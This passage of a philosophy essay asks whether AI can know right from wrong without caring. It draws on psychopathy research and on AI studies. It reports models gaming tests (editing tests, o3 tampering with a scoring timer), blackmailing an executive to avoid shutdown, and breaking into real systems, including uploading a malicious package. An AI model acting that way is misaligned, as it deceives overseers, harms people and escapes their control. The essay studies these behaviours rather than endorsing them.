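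Most people would also expect a machine with its own morality to do much more than predict. Under the test Lu (2026) proposes in *Meta-ethics and AI*, the machine must derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds that they conflict. The hospital agent could forecast many staff meetings without doing any of these. Lu says that the test is neutral between internalism and externalism, because an AI could commit itself to a plan without being moved by any feeling or desire. But a machine that derived and revised principles without ever intending to follow them would fail the test, much as it would fail a strict internalist's test for moral judgement.

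The third step amounts to strict internalism again, or something stronger. Suppose the agent works out the right answer for itself, as the accountant's imitator works out the total. Externalists will say it now has a true moral belief but may not care. Strict internalists will say it has made a moral judgement only if it is motivated, so they can't predict that it will be motivated until they know whether it has made one. Even if it is motivated, the motive might be too weak to change what it does.

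The argument seems to work only because "grasp" changes meaning between the second step and the third. A machine needs to grasp morality in the sense of modelling what people think about it, but the kind of grasp that might motivate is a moral judgement. Treating such a model as a moral judgement begs the question in favour of internalism, just as using the third version of the slogan begs the question against it.

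Optimists could still defend the bridging premise by showing that a mind without moral motives would be worse at something else a dangerous machine has to do well. Dung says that an objection to the orthogonality thesis has to take this form and show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without certain final goals. He leaves open whether developers could train an AI to handle a wide range of complicated tasks in the real world using almost any reward. There may be some such connection in people, at least, and Peter Railton thinks research on psychopaths supports it.

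## People who seem to know right from wrong without caring

Externalists usually cite psychopaths for the opposite purpose from Railton's, arguing that some know perfectly well that robbery is wrong and don't care. If even one person is like that, strict internalism is false.

Psychologists use "psychopathy" for a group of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt and empathy. In prisons and secure hospitals, clinicians usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which they fill in from interviews and official records. Researchers who study students or the general public use questionnaires, so their high scorers may be only somewhat more callous than average.

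### Rules that a teacher could change

Psychologists distinguish conventional rules from moral ones. A teacher can make it acceptable to talk in class by allowing it, but hitting a classmate is still wrong if the teacher allows it. Even young children can tell the two kinds of rules apart.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tried a test of this kind on ten psychopathic offenders and ten others. He expected the psychopathic men to say that an authority could make hitting acceptable, just as it could talking. Instead, they treated both as wrong, and said that nearly everything they were asked about would be wrong even if an authority allowed it. Blair suspected that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules. Internalists could welcome his result. If psychopaths know that people forbid hitting but don't understand how that rule differs from a rule against talking, they aren't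 clear examples of people who judge an act to be wrong and don't care.

An offender who hopes for release has a reason to call every act morally wrong. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni and colleagues, 2012) reports a test designed to get round this. The researchers told 109 imprisoned offenders that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and half only broke conventions, then asked them to sort the list. Offenders with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the rest. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying that they can.

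In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy objects that these instructions made the task too easy. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the answers, and an intelligent person can sort acts by noticing how other people talk about them. Offenders who scored high on the checklist's emotional traits still did worse. Levy argues that they had to use their own judgement when intelligence wasn't enough, and that their lack of feeling impaired it.

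If so, some of the successful offenders may have had only knowledge of usage, like a hospital agent that sorts unfair removals from fair ones. But intelligence helps people with most tests, including tests on subjects they care about, so the 54% figure doesn't show that these offenders were merely imitating others.

### Switches and footbridges

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 paper by Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, comes close to stating the slogan as a finding about people. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 men with no convictions. Each man read 21 dilemmas and said whether he would carry out the action described. In seven dilemmas the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was up close, such as pushing a heavy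 man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

All three groups were more willing to flip switches than to push people, with no significant differences between them. But the psychopathic men seemed to lack normal emotional reactions. In a separate stress test, their levels of the stress hormone cortisol didn't rise significantly, while those of the other two groups did. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal emotions to tell right from wrong in such cases, but probably do need them in order to care.

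This is a bold conclusion to base on 14 men, since a study that small would probably miss anything but a large difference. Another problem is that the question, "Would you do it?", asks people to predict their own behaviour rather than say what is right. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) found that students with more psychopathic traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they called acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites another study with the same pattern, and evidence that people high in psychopathy find moral conflicts less unpleasant.

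*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas like Cima's. Others used tests of moral reasoning, in which participants decide, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and which reasons matter most. Across all the studies, psychopathy had a correlation of 0.14 with unusual answers, so it accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.41 to 0.67. The average was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the small overall figure may be too high.

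Marshall and colleagues suggest that the simplest explanation may be that psychopaths understand morality but don't care to act on it, though they discuss other explanations. An unusual answer to a moral question also isn't always mistaken. They counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save five as a sign of a moral deficit, but many utilitarians would call it the right answer.

They also analysed a separate set of questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26) and fairness (−0.17), but hardly differed on loyalty (−0.07). They may know the same moral rules as everyone else but take some of them less seriously.

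*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a more recent experiment designed to separate those possibilities. Researchers asked some online participants whether they personally found an action acceptable, and asked others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy merely misunderstood what society condemns, their answers should have been equally unusual in both groups. The results suggested that they differed from other participants both in their understanding of society's standards and in their own standards.

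The difference in personal standards is awkward for externalists, because a man who knows that society condemns theft but doesn't condemn it himself isn't the amoralist they need.

In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) think trolley dilemmas miss the problem in psychopathy, because people can answer them from abstract principles. In three studies, people with more psychopathic traits differed clearly from others in how they judged acts that frighten someone, but barely in how they judged acts that cause physical harm. McDowell could say that these people don't fully see what is wrong with frightening someone, but that reply wouldn't cover physical harm, which they seem to judge much as others do.

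### Why both sides can accept the results

Suppose a later, much larger study finds a small difference between psychopaths and everyone else on a test of moral judgement. An externalist can say the difference is far too small to explain why some psychopaths rob and kill, so they must lack concern. An internalist can say it shows a flaw in their moral judgement that a test with easy questions would mostly fail to detect.

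Finding no difference between psychopaths and other people wouldn't settle the matter either. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that psychopaths often do as well as other people at sorting words such as "theft" and "charity" into wrong and right. Hare would say that someone can do this by using "wrong" in inverted commas, to report what others call wrong. The tests record only people's answers, and philosophers disagree about the state of mind behind them.

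Externalists also need examples of people with no moral motivation at all, because strict internalism allows for a robber who feels slightly reluctant to hurt his victim but wants the money more. Asking him about trolley problems won't reveal whether he feels that reluctance.

### People who learned right from wrong before an injury

Adina Roskies looked for better examples among people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the forehead and above the eyes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* mentions the best-known patient, Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848. Doctors sometimes call the condition "acquired sociopathy". These patients can be as intelligent as they were before the damage and can still say what people ought to do, but they often behave badly and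 seem unmoved by what they say.

People who had a brain injury as adults are harder for internalists to explain away than psychopaths are. Someone injured at 35 learned the word "wrong" as other children do, and spent decades using it with the usual feelings. It would be strange if the injury removed the person's understanding of that word but left the rest of their vocabulary intact.

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argues that these patients pose a dilemma for internalists. Internalists can either weaken their view until no patient could refute it, which makes it uninteresting, or keep a substantial claim about how moral beliefs motivate people, which the patients show to be false.

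Michael Cholbi replied that the patients don't have moral beliefs. Roskies (2006) answered in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that, given his own commitments, Cholbi can explain their behaviour only if he accepts that they do have moral beliefs.

There is some evidence that the injury affects judgement as well as motivation. Cima and colleagues describe research in which patients with the injury agreed with other people about most dilemmas, but were more willing to approve of acts like pushing the man off the footbridge. This gives internalists only limited help, because a patient who approves of pushing the man may still think that stealing from a friend is wrong, and internalists have to explain that belief too.

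The evidence that the patients lack motivation is also indirect. For example, they don't sweat as other people do when they look at disturbing pictures. Sweating may be a sign of emotion, but people can be motivated to keep a promise without sweating.

I think conditional internalists have the best reply. Many of these patients also ruin their finances and lose their jobs, even though they can describe the sensible course of action. If they fail to act on their judgements about their own interests as well as their moral ones, it is natural to call them practically irrational. Smith's version of internalism then survives, though Roskies would say this is because it makes a weak claim.

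### What people say about someone who isn't moved

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what we would ordinarily say about an amoralist, so several researchers have asked non-philosophers. In 2002, Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who has killed people for money. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that it is wrong, 85% said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against Smith.

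Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, put the same question to 93 people online, and only 48% said yes. They also criticized the story because it doesn't rule out that John has some slight moral motivation, and because readers who want to blame a killer may be quick to say that he understood what he was doing.

They therefore wrote a milder story about a woman called Anna, who is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, 20 dollars will go to starving children. Anna classifies not taking the left one as "morally wrong", but she feels no impulse to take it and tells the cashier that she doesn't care which phone she gets. The other phone offers her nothing extra, so self-interest can't be outweighing a faint moral motive. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference and the question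 they asked. Between 33 and 88 people answered each version, and the table gives the share who said yes.

| Anna's situation | Does she understand that it is wrong? | Does she believe it? | Does she herself think it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is tempted by a phone in another colour, struggles, and gives in | 85% | 80% | Not asked |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% | Not asked |
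| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| The story doesn't explain her indifference | 55% | 36% | Not asked |
| She calls acts "wrong" only because most people do | 51% | 45% | 20% |

People were much more willing to say that the callous Anna understands than that she believes. They were also more willing to say she had a moral belief when something familiar, such as a crisis, had blocked her usual motivation. This is roughly what a conditional internalist would predict, and Björnsson and colleagues tentatively conclude that most people are internalists about moral belief.

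The last row also supports them. When Anna was only following other people's usage, 45% still said she "believes" that her choice is wrong, so an ordinary speaker who says that a psychopath believes something is wrong may not mean that the psychopath judges it to be wrong. But the wording "herself thinks" largely removes this ambiguity, and about half of those who read about the callous Anna still said yes. They, at least, didn't seem to think that she was just reporting what others say.

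Strandberg and Björklund, two members of the same team, had got very different results in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*. They asked 176 people, nearly all students, about Anna, who watches a programme on a famine and isn't at all motivated to give money. The question was whether she could think she is morally required to give. In the basic story, 76% said yes. The figure was 79% both when the story described her as mentally healthy and when it described her as depressed, but 60% when she was apathetic and 42% when she was a psychopath.

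Most of those answers favour externalism. But "could it be the case" can mean "for all we know". Someone who reads it that way might accept that Anna holds the view, even if they haven't considered whether a person can really make a moral judgement and be indifferent to it. The low figure for the psychopath is odd on either theory, since externalists often treat psychopaths as their clearest examples.

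*In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, by Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri, offers an explanation for the disagreement. Buckwalter and Turri distinguish *thin* belief, which only requires storing something as true, from *thick* belief, which also involves some emotional endorsement or readiness to act. In one story, Michael is a sandwich shop worker who used to be honest. After his boss passes him over for promotion, he loses all motivation to be honest and starts lying about his overtime. Only 17% of participants said Michael "believes" he ought to tell the truth, but 76% said that "at least on some level" he "thinks" so. They conclude that internalists are right about thick belief, that externalists are right about thin belief, and that the dispute is merely verbal.

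They checked that people don't say yes about just anyone. When the story was about a politician who had never cared about the poor, only 6% said that on some level he thinks he ought to help them. Still, the phrase "at least on some level" makes it easy to say yes. The word "thinks" may matter less, because Björnsson and colleagues found little difference between "believes" and "herself thinks" when they asked about the callous Anna. When Buckwalter and Turri added that Michael knew of no good moral reason to lie, the figures were 55% and 16%, so nearly half denied him even the thin belief.

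I don't think the distinction makes the whole dispute just about words. Even if "belief" has two senses, we can still ask whether the hospital agent's thin belief that deletion is wrong counts as judging it wrong, or is only a stored fact about what people condemn.

Another experiment they discuss is relevant to the word "knows" in the slogan. Participants were told about Karen, whose parents taught her that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, and who still accepts this. In a physics exam, she marks "The Earth revolves around the sun" as true. Nearly half said that Karen knows the Earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. If ordinary speakers can call that knowledge, many would presumably also say that a machine "knows" an act is wrong when it gives the right answer in an ethics exam, whether or not it makes moral judgements.

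### Railton's hypothesis about learning

Externalists see psychopaths as people with normal knowledge who lack concern. Railton emphasises that psychopaths have other problems too, including cognitive ones. In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, he suggests that people may have to develop sensitivity to evidence and to moral considerations together. If the same were true of machines, a highly intelligent system's sensitivity to moral considerations would be "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its other abilities.

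For example, a girl who minds when her brother cries might want to find out what upset him, and so learn about fear, disappointment and broken promises. If she didn't mind, she would have less reason to pay attention, and she may grow up worse at predicting people as well as less kind to them.

An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that young offenders with psychopathic traits have a wider range of problems with moral reasoning than adults with such traits. Their reasoning may mature later, in which case concern could help people learn about morality early without being necessary. Or they may simply learn to give acceptable answers, in which case the adults who did well in the studies may know less than they seem to.

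Early brain injuries also provide some support. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Unlike people injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral questions, as we would expect if the damaged region helps people learn morality. They were also bad at considering the future consequences of their decisions. But their basic cognitive abilities were normal, so if moral and general learning do depend on each other, moral learning can still be impaired without ruining general learning.

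Two abilities can also fail together without either depending on the other. A stroke on the left side of the brain often affects both speech and the right hand because nearby regions control them, but people can learn to talk without a working right hand. Psychopaths' problems with learning and with concern might similarly share a cause in the human brain.

Whether the human evidence applies to machines depends largely on why the two kinds of learning go together in people. If children need emotions such as distress at other people's pain to direct their attention, a machine that directs its attention another way could learn the same facts without acquiring the concern. But perhaps any learner would find it hard to understand people well without giving their interests some weight. Then the human evidence would be relevant to machines, though findings from two unusual adults and a few groups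 of offenders can't establish a rule for every possible learner.

Railton claims only that moral responsiveness might come by default with general intelligence and be difficult to remove, not that every superintelligence would be moral. Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as having moral goals. That reply works if the machine only learns to recognise what matters morally, but it works less well if learning to recognise such things requires caring about some of them. Researchers could test whether caring is required more directly on machines than on people, by training systems to predict human reactions equally well and checking whether those with less concern for people do worse at anything else.

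## What current AI systems know, say and do

Language models offer a first chance to check how far a machine can understand people without caring about them. Companies train these models to predict text, including a lot of people's writing about what they want and what they think is wrong, and then train them further to be helpful and avoid harm. The resulting systems can discuss a hospital waiting list about as sensibly as the staff could, and companies increasingly let them act as agents.

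### Barnett's argument with MIRI

In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, understood English very well but had no such control. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so skilled with language so early.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett argued that this should have made MIRI more hopeful. He thought MIRI had worried both about specifying a function that rates outcomes as people would and about getting a machine to maximise it. As evidence, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective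 left out other things Mickey cared about.

Barnett thought GPT-4 had come close to solving the first problem, because it could judge outcomes nearly as well as an average person. He wasn't accusing MIRI of expecting machines to misunderstand us. A machine that understood our values might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 would describe them to anyone who asked. Instead of deciding how much weight to give the staff's objections, the hospital's programmers could therefore have the agent describe each plan to GPT-4 and carry out the one GPT-4 rated best.

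In the discussion below *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might be part of the machine if anyone could build one, but they don't bring it much closer.

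Bensinger expected beliefs and preferences to develop so differently because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, by making its predictions fail, whereas an AI with the wrong preferences needn't be any worse at predicting. Another commenter, 1a3orn, objected that training can correct both, since developers can penalise bad conduct as heavily as bad predictions. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, but believes it will get to calculate more of them if it does what its trainers want. It would get the same marks in training as an AI that shared the trainers' goal.

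That is a good answer to anyone who thinks high marks prove concern, but it doesn't show that training usually produces such an AI, and 1a3orn could fairly ask why it would.

Using GPT-4 as the scoring rule is also a problem because a hospital agent that searched through millions of plans would tend to find the ones GPT-4 overrates, such as one whose description omits the falsified records. Yudkowsky said in a second reply that no sane approach would put a model's predictions about human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence.

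Barnett was right that people at MIRI had described specifying our values as a hard problem, and GPT-4 did supply a rough version of what they had thought was missing. But he said explicitly that he wasn't arguing that GPT-4 cared about human values, so this part of his case doesn't bear on the slogan. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he went further. He allowed that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but found this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises, as a person's would. Vojta Kovarik, who took MIRI's side in the discussion, was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. He thought the real problem had always been to make powerful systems care *robustly*, so that they would go on caring under much more pressure.

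Developers have since replaced GPT-4 with far more capable models, and researchers have tested many of them.

### Moral words in new cases

If McDowell's argument about words like "cruel" is right, a machine with no grasp of our concerns will go wrong in unfamiliar cases. Models do quite well by the standards of ordinary readers, though. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, 2025) showed Americans advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure what readers thought of the advice, and readers can rate well-written advice highly even when it isn't wise.

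*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people where self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more inclined to recommend doing nothing where a rule conflicted with a better outcome. In a second experiment, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question, a bias the human participants didn't share. Such a model might answer "no" both when you ask whether to tell a friend's secret and when you ask whether to keep it.

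Someone who had made up their mind about the secret wouldn't change it because of the wording. But McDowell's outsider is supposed to fail for lack of insight into what cruelty is, whereas these models seem to have failed because of how they were trained. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably caused the bias.

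*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) examines how models reason about moral scenarios as well as what they conclude. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, listing considerations that good reasoning should mention or avoid. A model's scores in mathematics, programming and science poorly predicted how well it met these criteria. This is weak evidence against the hope that moral understanding comes automatically with general intelligence. It does not show whether the models that reasoned best also behaved best.

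### What models say they would do

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how much they agreed with various values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or went against those values. They used about 14,800 actions, set in 12 cultures, and found that the choices often didn't match the stated values. These choices are still statements about what a model would do, since the models picked actions from a list and didn't carry them out.

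Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, compared what models said with what they did when they had real tools. They first described awkward work situations to seven models and offered an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped so that everything appears to pass. Answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut in one of 700 answers.

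Five of the models then worked as agents on 20 small programming tasks. Each task came with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. For example, under one specification, a program that recognises palindromes had to ignore capitals and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each agent was told to follow the specification and not to change the test file. It was also told that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Ozer and Nti counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that passed the contradictory one.

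| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |

GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in the first experiment. In their reasoning, the three models that cheated recognised the conflict 95% of the time, but they clearly disclosed it in only 27% of runs.

This behavior closely resembles what the slogan describes, but it stopped when Ozer and Nti later added a sentence to the instructions saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. None of the seven models cheated in 280 more attempts. The original instructions had conflicted, and some agents may have thought the user most wanted "all tests pass". An agent that fits the letter reading of the slogan would also have stopped cheating, because the new sentence changes what the instructions literally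 require. The low rate of disclosure is harder to excuse, because an agent that was unsure what the user wanted had good reason to mention the problem.

Neither pressure, in the form of threats and criticism, nor a warning that a human auditor would review every change had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. In the first experiment, models told to assume human impulses such as stress and fear chose shortcuts in 64 of 700 answers. Those answers were full of the excuses that criminologists find among offenders, who use them to suspend norms they otherwise accept. The excuses don't show that the models accepted the norms too, because the models learned to write from people, and people who describe taking a shortcut usually include an excuse.

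### Explaining why a model acts against our wishes

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (July 2026), Schneier and Raghavan propose that researchers routinely measure the gap between what users ask for and what agents do. They distinguish agents that misread a request, such as one that buys a coffee plantation when you wanted a cup, from agents that do what was asked but cause harm in the process, such as one that books your flight by hacking the airline. Their tests would include tasks that nobody can do honestly, and would run the same model with different tools and amounts of freedom.

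A high score on such a measure would show that an agent often does what we don't want, but not why. The hospital agent could delete the 900 names for at least four reasons, and the slogan describes only one.

| Explanation | The hospital agent | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | It expects the staff to object and gives this no weight | A threat to its short list |
| Concern outweighed | The objections count, but the short list counts for more | A stronger objection, or a weaker goal |
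| False belief | It thinks it is working on a practice copy of the list | Evidence that the list is real |
| Knowledge not used | It would call deletion wrong if someone asked, but doesn't consider the matter | A reminder |

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, published the best-known evidence in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer so the work seemed to take almost no time. o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could usually see how METR would score it, and in 0.7% of runs on a broader set, where it usually couldn't.

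When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its approach had followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times. So o3 had the knowledge and could report it, but that doesn't show that it used the knowledge while working. People who have just cut a corner will often admit it when asked, even though they weren't thinking about it at the time.

If forgetfulness explains the cheating, a reminder should help. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes tests of five models, including o3, in which o3 cheated by far the most and often did so even when the instructions told it not to. This counts against mere forgetfulness, though small changes in wording could affect the results a good deal. Indifference fits o3's behaviour better, but so does a strong habit. OpenAI trained o3 by rewarding it for solving problems, and a model that sometimes got the reward by cheating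 would have learned to cheat again.

More recent models differ greatly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports tests of eight models on twenty programming tasks, with three attempts at each. More of the models tended to cheat on harder tasks, and recent Claude models no longer showed the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. Researchers have to define cheating before they can measure it, and the paper treats some suspicious-looking searches as ordinary engineering.

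In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used everyday stories about things going badly, none of which involved cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity associated with such situations in three models. As a model failed at a difficult programming task, the pattern grew stronger over the turns before the model cheated. When the researchers moderately weakened the pattern in one model, Qwen3.6-27B, the model cheated less. This looks more like restraint weakening as failures accumulate than like an indifferent agent cheating whenever it pays, though an indifferent agent would also try honest methods first if they usually worked.

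When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues weakened the pattern further, Qwen began to read failing tests as passing. An intervention that seems to make a model more honest could therefore work partly by making it worse at detecting failure. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was no stronger in runs that ended in cheating than in those that ended in honest failure, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

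### Blackmail and a false belief

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one version, the model reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. When nothing threatened the models or their goals, they didn't blackmail anyone.

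Unlike o3, some of these models considered the moral objection before they acted. Grok 3 Beta described blackmail in its reasoning as risky and unethical, then decided that it might be the most effective choice. So it was drawing on what it knew, and two of the four explanations remain plausible. The model may have given some weight to the wrongness of blackmail but more to its own survival, or it may have given ethics no weight and mentioned it only because people who deliberate in stories usually do. Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. That drop could occur in an agent whose moral concern had been outweighed or in one that cares only about instructions.

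The models may have realised that Kyle was fictional. The email contained little besides a threat, a deadline and a secret, which is a familiar setup for blackmail in thrillers. Anthropic therefore had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This suggests that it wasn't just playing along with a story. But the researchers couldn't assign these beliefs at random, and a model that had already settled on blackmail may have been more likely to describe the situation as real.

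A false belief had more serious consequences in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside computer systems during hacking tests. The instructions said that everything was a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

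If the models believed they were attacking imaginary companies, they didn't knowingly act against anyone's wishes, so the slogan doesn't describe them. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing, which supports that interpretation. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

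A false belief can itself be a sign of too little concern. Suppose the hospital agent thinks it is working on a practice list, and then a patient on the list rings to ask about her operation. A kind clerk would stop and check. If the agent explained the call away as part of the exercise, it would hold its false belief partly because it cared too little about being wrong. Sinhababu's view that desire directs attention predicts this. However, the models had been told explicitly that nothing was real, and they may have learned from many simulations in training to ignore signs to the contrary. Their actions would look much the same whether they were careless or wrongly trusted what they had been told.

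### Training models on reasons

If models sometimes behave badly despite knowing better, developers can try to get them to act on what they know. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of doing this on older Claude models, using tests like the one about Kyle to measure the results.

Training on examples that closely resembled the test improved the model's test scores but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked better, reducing the misbehaviour to about zero. This surprised the researchers, because the model had only practised giving advice in a chat, whereas the test put it in a dilemma of its own and gave it tools to act with. Stories about AIs behaving admirably and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's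 statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped. These texts didn't show the model what to do in the test, and their effect lasted through later training by trial and error.

In these models, learning to explain what somebody else ought to do changed what the model itself did. That is roughly what someone who thinks moral knowledge motivates would hope to see. A Humean can explain it too. Many of the texts describe an AI that cares about people, and a model that learned to continue them may have picked up that character's aims along with its opinions. In that case, the training supplied a desire as well as a belief. To separate these explanations, researchers could train a model on equally thoughtful advice from an adviser who plainly doesn't care, and see whether the model's conduct improves as much.

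The result may also not generalize far. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A score of zero on one kind of fictional dilemma could reflect such a narrow change. Kovarik's demand for concern that holds up under pressure is much harder to test, because nobody can list the pressures in advance.

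### Why a trained link isn't a necessary one

Even if training made every Claude model avoid whatever it called wrong, that wouldn't support internalism, which holds that the link between moral judgement and motive is necessary. It would show only that Anthropic had trained its models both to call deletion wrong and to avoid it. Externalists accept contingent links of this kind, as Brink does when he appeals to sympathy.

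Developers can also break the link. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. In about 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions, the trained model gave harmful advice or said, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. Identical code had no such effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. It is very unlikely that a few thousand examples erased what GPT-4o had learned about ethics from a vast amount of human writing.

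A strict internalist can reply, as with psychopaths, that the model stopped making moral judgements and kept only its knowledge of how moral words are used, or that it had never made moral judgements.

Lu takes the second view of current models. He argues that they produce sentences that look like moral judgements by predicting the next word, and that they can't work out for themselves which principles to follow. In his view, their refusals to help with something harmful come from constraints that people imposed. Lu compares them with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. People attributed its success to its speed and the rules its programmers had given it, rather than to insight. They came to speak differently about AlphaGo, which found Go moves that professional players later studied and adopted. Lu thinks we should say that a machine has its own ethics only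 when, as with AlphaGo, the rules we gave it no longer explain what it does best.

The point about predicting words is weak, since models also write correct mathematical proofs one word at a time, and we don't conclude that the proofs involved no reasoning. A contributor to the argument about Barnett's essay asked the sceptics how they knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Max H answered that the processing inside such models isn't remotely like what happens in a brain, and that he would readily ascribe preferences to a complete simulation of a brain. His answer gives a sufficient condition for having preferences, but it doesn't settle whether a system that falls short of that condition could have them.

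The experiments give the sceptics some better evidence. A person who judges it wrong to keep a secret doesn't reverse that judgement when someone rephrases the question, but most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested did. GPT-5.6 rejected every shortcut in conversation and then took most of the ones it came across. If it had a view about shortcuts, it isn't obvious whether its answers or its actions expressed it. But people are inconsistent too, and we usually say they have moral views they don't live up to.

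Lu's complaint that other people imposed the models' principles is harder to assess after *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic wrote the constitution, so Claude's good behaviour isn't independent of its makers. Children don't invent their morality either, though most adults can sometimes revise the principles they were taught, as Lu's test requires. A model can easily write an essay proposing such a revision, so it would be stronger evidence if a model worked out a revised principle that its trainers hadn't wanted and kept to it in its work as an agent when nobody had asked about ethics.
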